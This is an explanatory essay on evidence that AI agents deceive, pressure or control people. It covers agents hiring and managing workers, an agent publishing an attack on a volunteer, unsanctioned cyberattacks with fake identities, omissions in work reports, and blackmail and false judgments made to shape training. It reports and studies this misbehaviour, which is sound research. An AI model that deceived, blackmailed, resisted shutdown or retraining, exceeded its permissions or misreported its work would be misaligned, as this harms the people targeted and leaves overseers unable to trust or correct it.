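These models did not need a plan for winning approval, because training strengthened whichever replies had earned it. Their behavior resembles that of the earlier recommender, which gained clicks by making readers angrier, an example of what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. The users were simulated, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how many chatbots in use have learned to behave this way.

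### Agents that hire and supervise people

In 2023 OpenAI reported that, during a test, a worker GPT-4 was trying to hire asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 pretended to be a person with a visual impairment. By 2026, AI agents were openly hiring people.

The website RentAHuman, which two software engineers launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for physical tasks. Semafor counted more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent that people had assigned to help run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. It seems to have made that decision itself.

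Y Combinator, which invests in the company, lists more ambitious uses, such as collecting data for robotics firms and staffing a laundromat managed by AI. But there seem to be far more workers than jobs. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) puts the number of people on the site in the hundreds of thousands. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Anyone on the site can ignore an offer, so this is trade, and it is still far from an economy in which AI directs most physical labour.

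Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI behaves when it runs a business, has given agents more authority over people. Since April 2026, its agent Luna has managed a shop in San Francisco and its agent Mona has managed a café in Stockholm. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (roughly, "I'd love AI to replace my boss, right now"; 2026) describes how the two agents advertise jobs, interview applicants by phone, set wages and arrange shifts.

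Luna and Mona have both been very lenient. Mona offered one applicant for a barista job more than they had asked for. Together they approved all 26 requests for time off. One approval meant closing the shop for a day so that an employee could go to a friend's graduation, even though the employee had offered to come to work. Luna also let someone work every day for a month to save for a car, until the researchers stepped in because local law did not allow it.

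In August Luna became known for firing a worker, as in the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal after researchers told it to look up the staff handbook. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. It also cites Andon Labs as saying that Luna had given repeated warnings, whereas Huxiu says Luna never issued a formal warning for any of its staff's 27 late arrivals. Both could be true if the warnings were informal.

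Andon Labs chose the businesses and could overrule the agents, but the agents made most of the everyday decisions. Luna closed the shop for a graduation, which an AI that saw its staff only as a means to profit would probably not have done. This does not show that Luna cared about its staff, because a habit of agreeing to requests would lead to the same decision.

In February 2026, another agent, MJ Rathbun, offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the volunteer's account, describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

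The anonymous operator later said that the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and that nobody had told it to attack anyone. But the operator had let the agent answer criticism by itself, and its instructions included "Don't stand down". The volunteer estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. If the most likely account is right, a person chose the goal, and the agent decided to pursue it by damaging someone's reputation. The agent later published an apology.

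### Results from autumn 2026

Tests of the newest models give mixed results. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic office and web-browsing tasks. But in simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by earlier OpenAI models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the overall rate.

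Fake identities can deceive people, such as the volunteers who decide which code to accept. The volunteers here were simulated too. UK AISI had also turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the figure measures what the model tried to do, not what it would achieve for an ordinary user.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's safety report, summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These omissions could mislead a manager, though they might be poor reporting rather than a plan to deceive.

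GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which already showed them often. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had warned about this with the earlier model. Transformer quotes Apollo's view that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

Anthropic tested how well a version of its Mythos 5.1 model without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range of the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between capable models. The test also didn't measure how often the model would manipulate people without being asked.

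Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some relevant transcripts, so these figures do not give a reliable rate. The incidents show that models sometimes exceed their permissions outside simulations, but breaking into a computer is different from pressuring its owner.

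### Four explanations and how to test them

A model that blackmails or deceives someone may be doing so to serve a stable goal. It may instead be imitating stories, reacting to an artificial test or following its instructions too single-mindedly. More than one of these explanations could be true.

Anthropic blames the blackmail mainly on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's safety training, mostly on ordinary chats, did not prepare it to act as an agent, so it treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued as a fictional AI might. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

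This is good evidence for imitation, because a new name should make little difference to an AI with a firm goal of its own. But the threat would be just as real to the victim even if the model had learned the behavior from novels about machines like Colossus.

The best evidence that models pursue a stable goal comes from a test in which Lynch and colleagues asked them to judge other AI systems. Each judge read a transcript in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether the AI had complied. When Claude Opus 4.8 knew that a truthful answer would help train future models not to refuse, it falsely said the AI had complied in 74.4 percent of cases. The rate fell to 3.3 percent when a false answer would have that effect.

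The transcript and the correct answer were the same in both versions, so the model was responding to the consequences of its answer. The researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about, and other companies' models gave far fewer false answers. More precise instructions also made false answers much rarer, which suggests that the models were not pursuing their preferred outcome no matter what.

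Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, because a model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than usual. Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed more often when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. In a simulated vending business, however, Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded with competitors. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its remark that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

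**Instruction-following.** Researchers had told the models in the blackmail experiments to pursue a goal, and the models almost never did harm when both the threat of shutdown and the conflict over goals were removed. A model may also deceive people because a user wants it to. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a company founder asked for help hiding from investors a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified records in all 20 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one. Because the founder chose the goal and the victims, the main danger in that case was that the AI was too obedient.

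| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| A stable goal | The model pursues the same outcome in unrelated tasks, without instructions to, and drops a tactic that no longer helps |
| Imitation | Behaviour changes with the AI's name or the style of the story, and continues even when it achieves nothing |
| An artificial test | Behaviour changes when the model has more or less reason to think the situation is real |
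| Instruction-following | Behaviour stops when someone removes or rewords the assigned goal |

Researchers could separate the first two explanations by changing the blackmail scenario so that the executive is still having an affair but can no longer cancel the shutdown. A model that used blackmail to avoid shutdown would then have no reason to threaten him, while one that was continuing a thriller might do it anyway. If a model stopped making the threat, researchers would still need to find out whether it had tried to avoid shutdown for goals of its own or only to finish the task it was given.

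An AI that uses people to finish a task may not want lasting power over them. Atlas tried to influence one employee in one simulation, and MJ Rathbun attacked one volunteer. Luna's staff can resign, and the experimenters can switch Luna off. Better evidence of an inclination towards instrumental control would be an agent that spent months, without instructions, collecting secrets about its managers for later use, or making it harder for workers to leave and for anyone to replace the agent.
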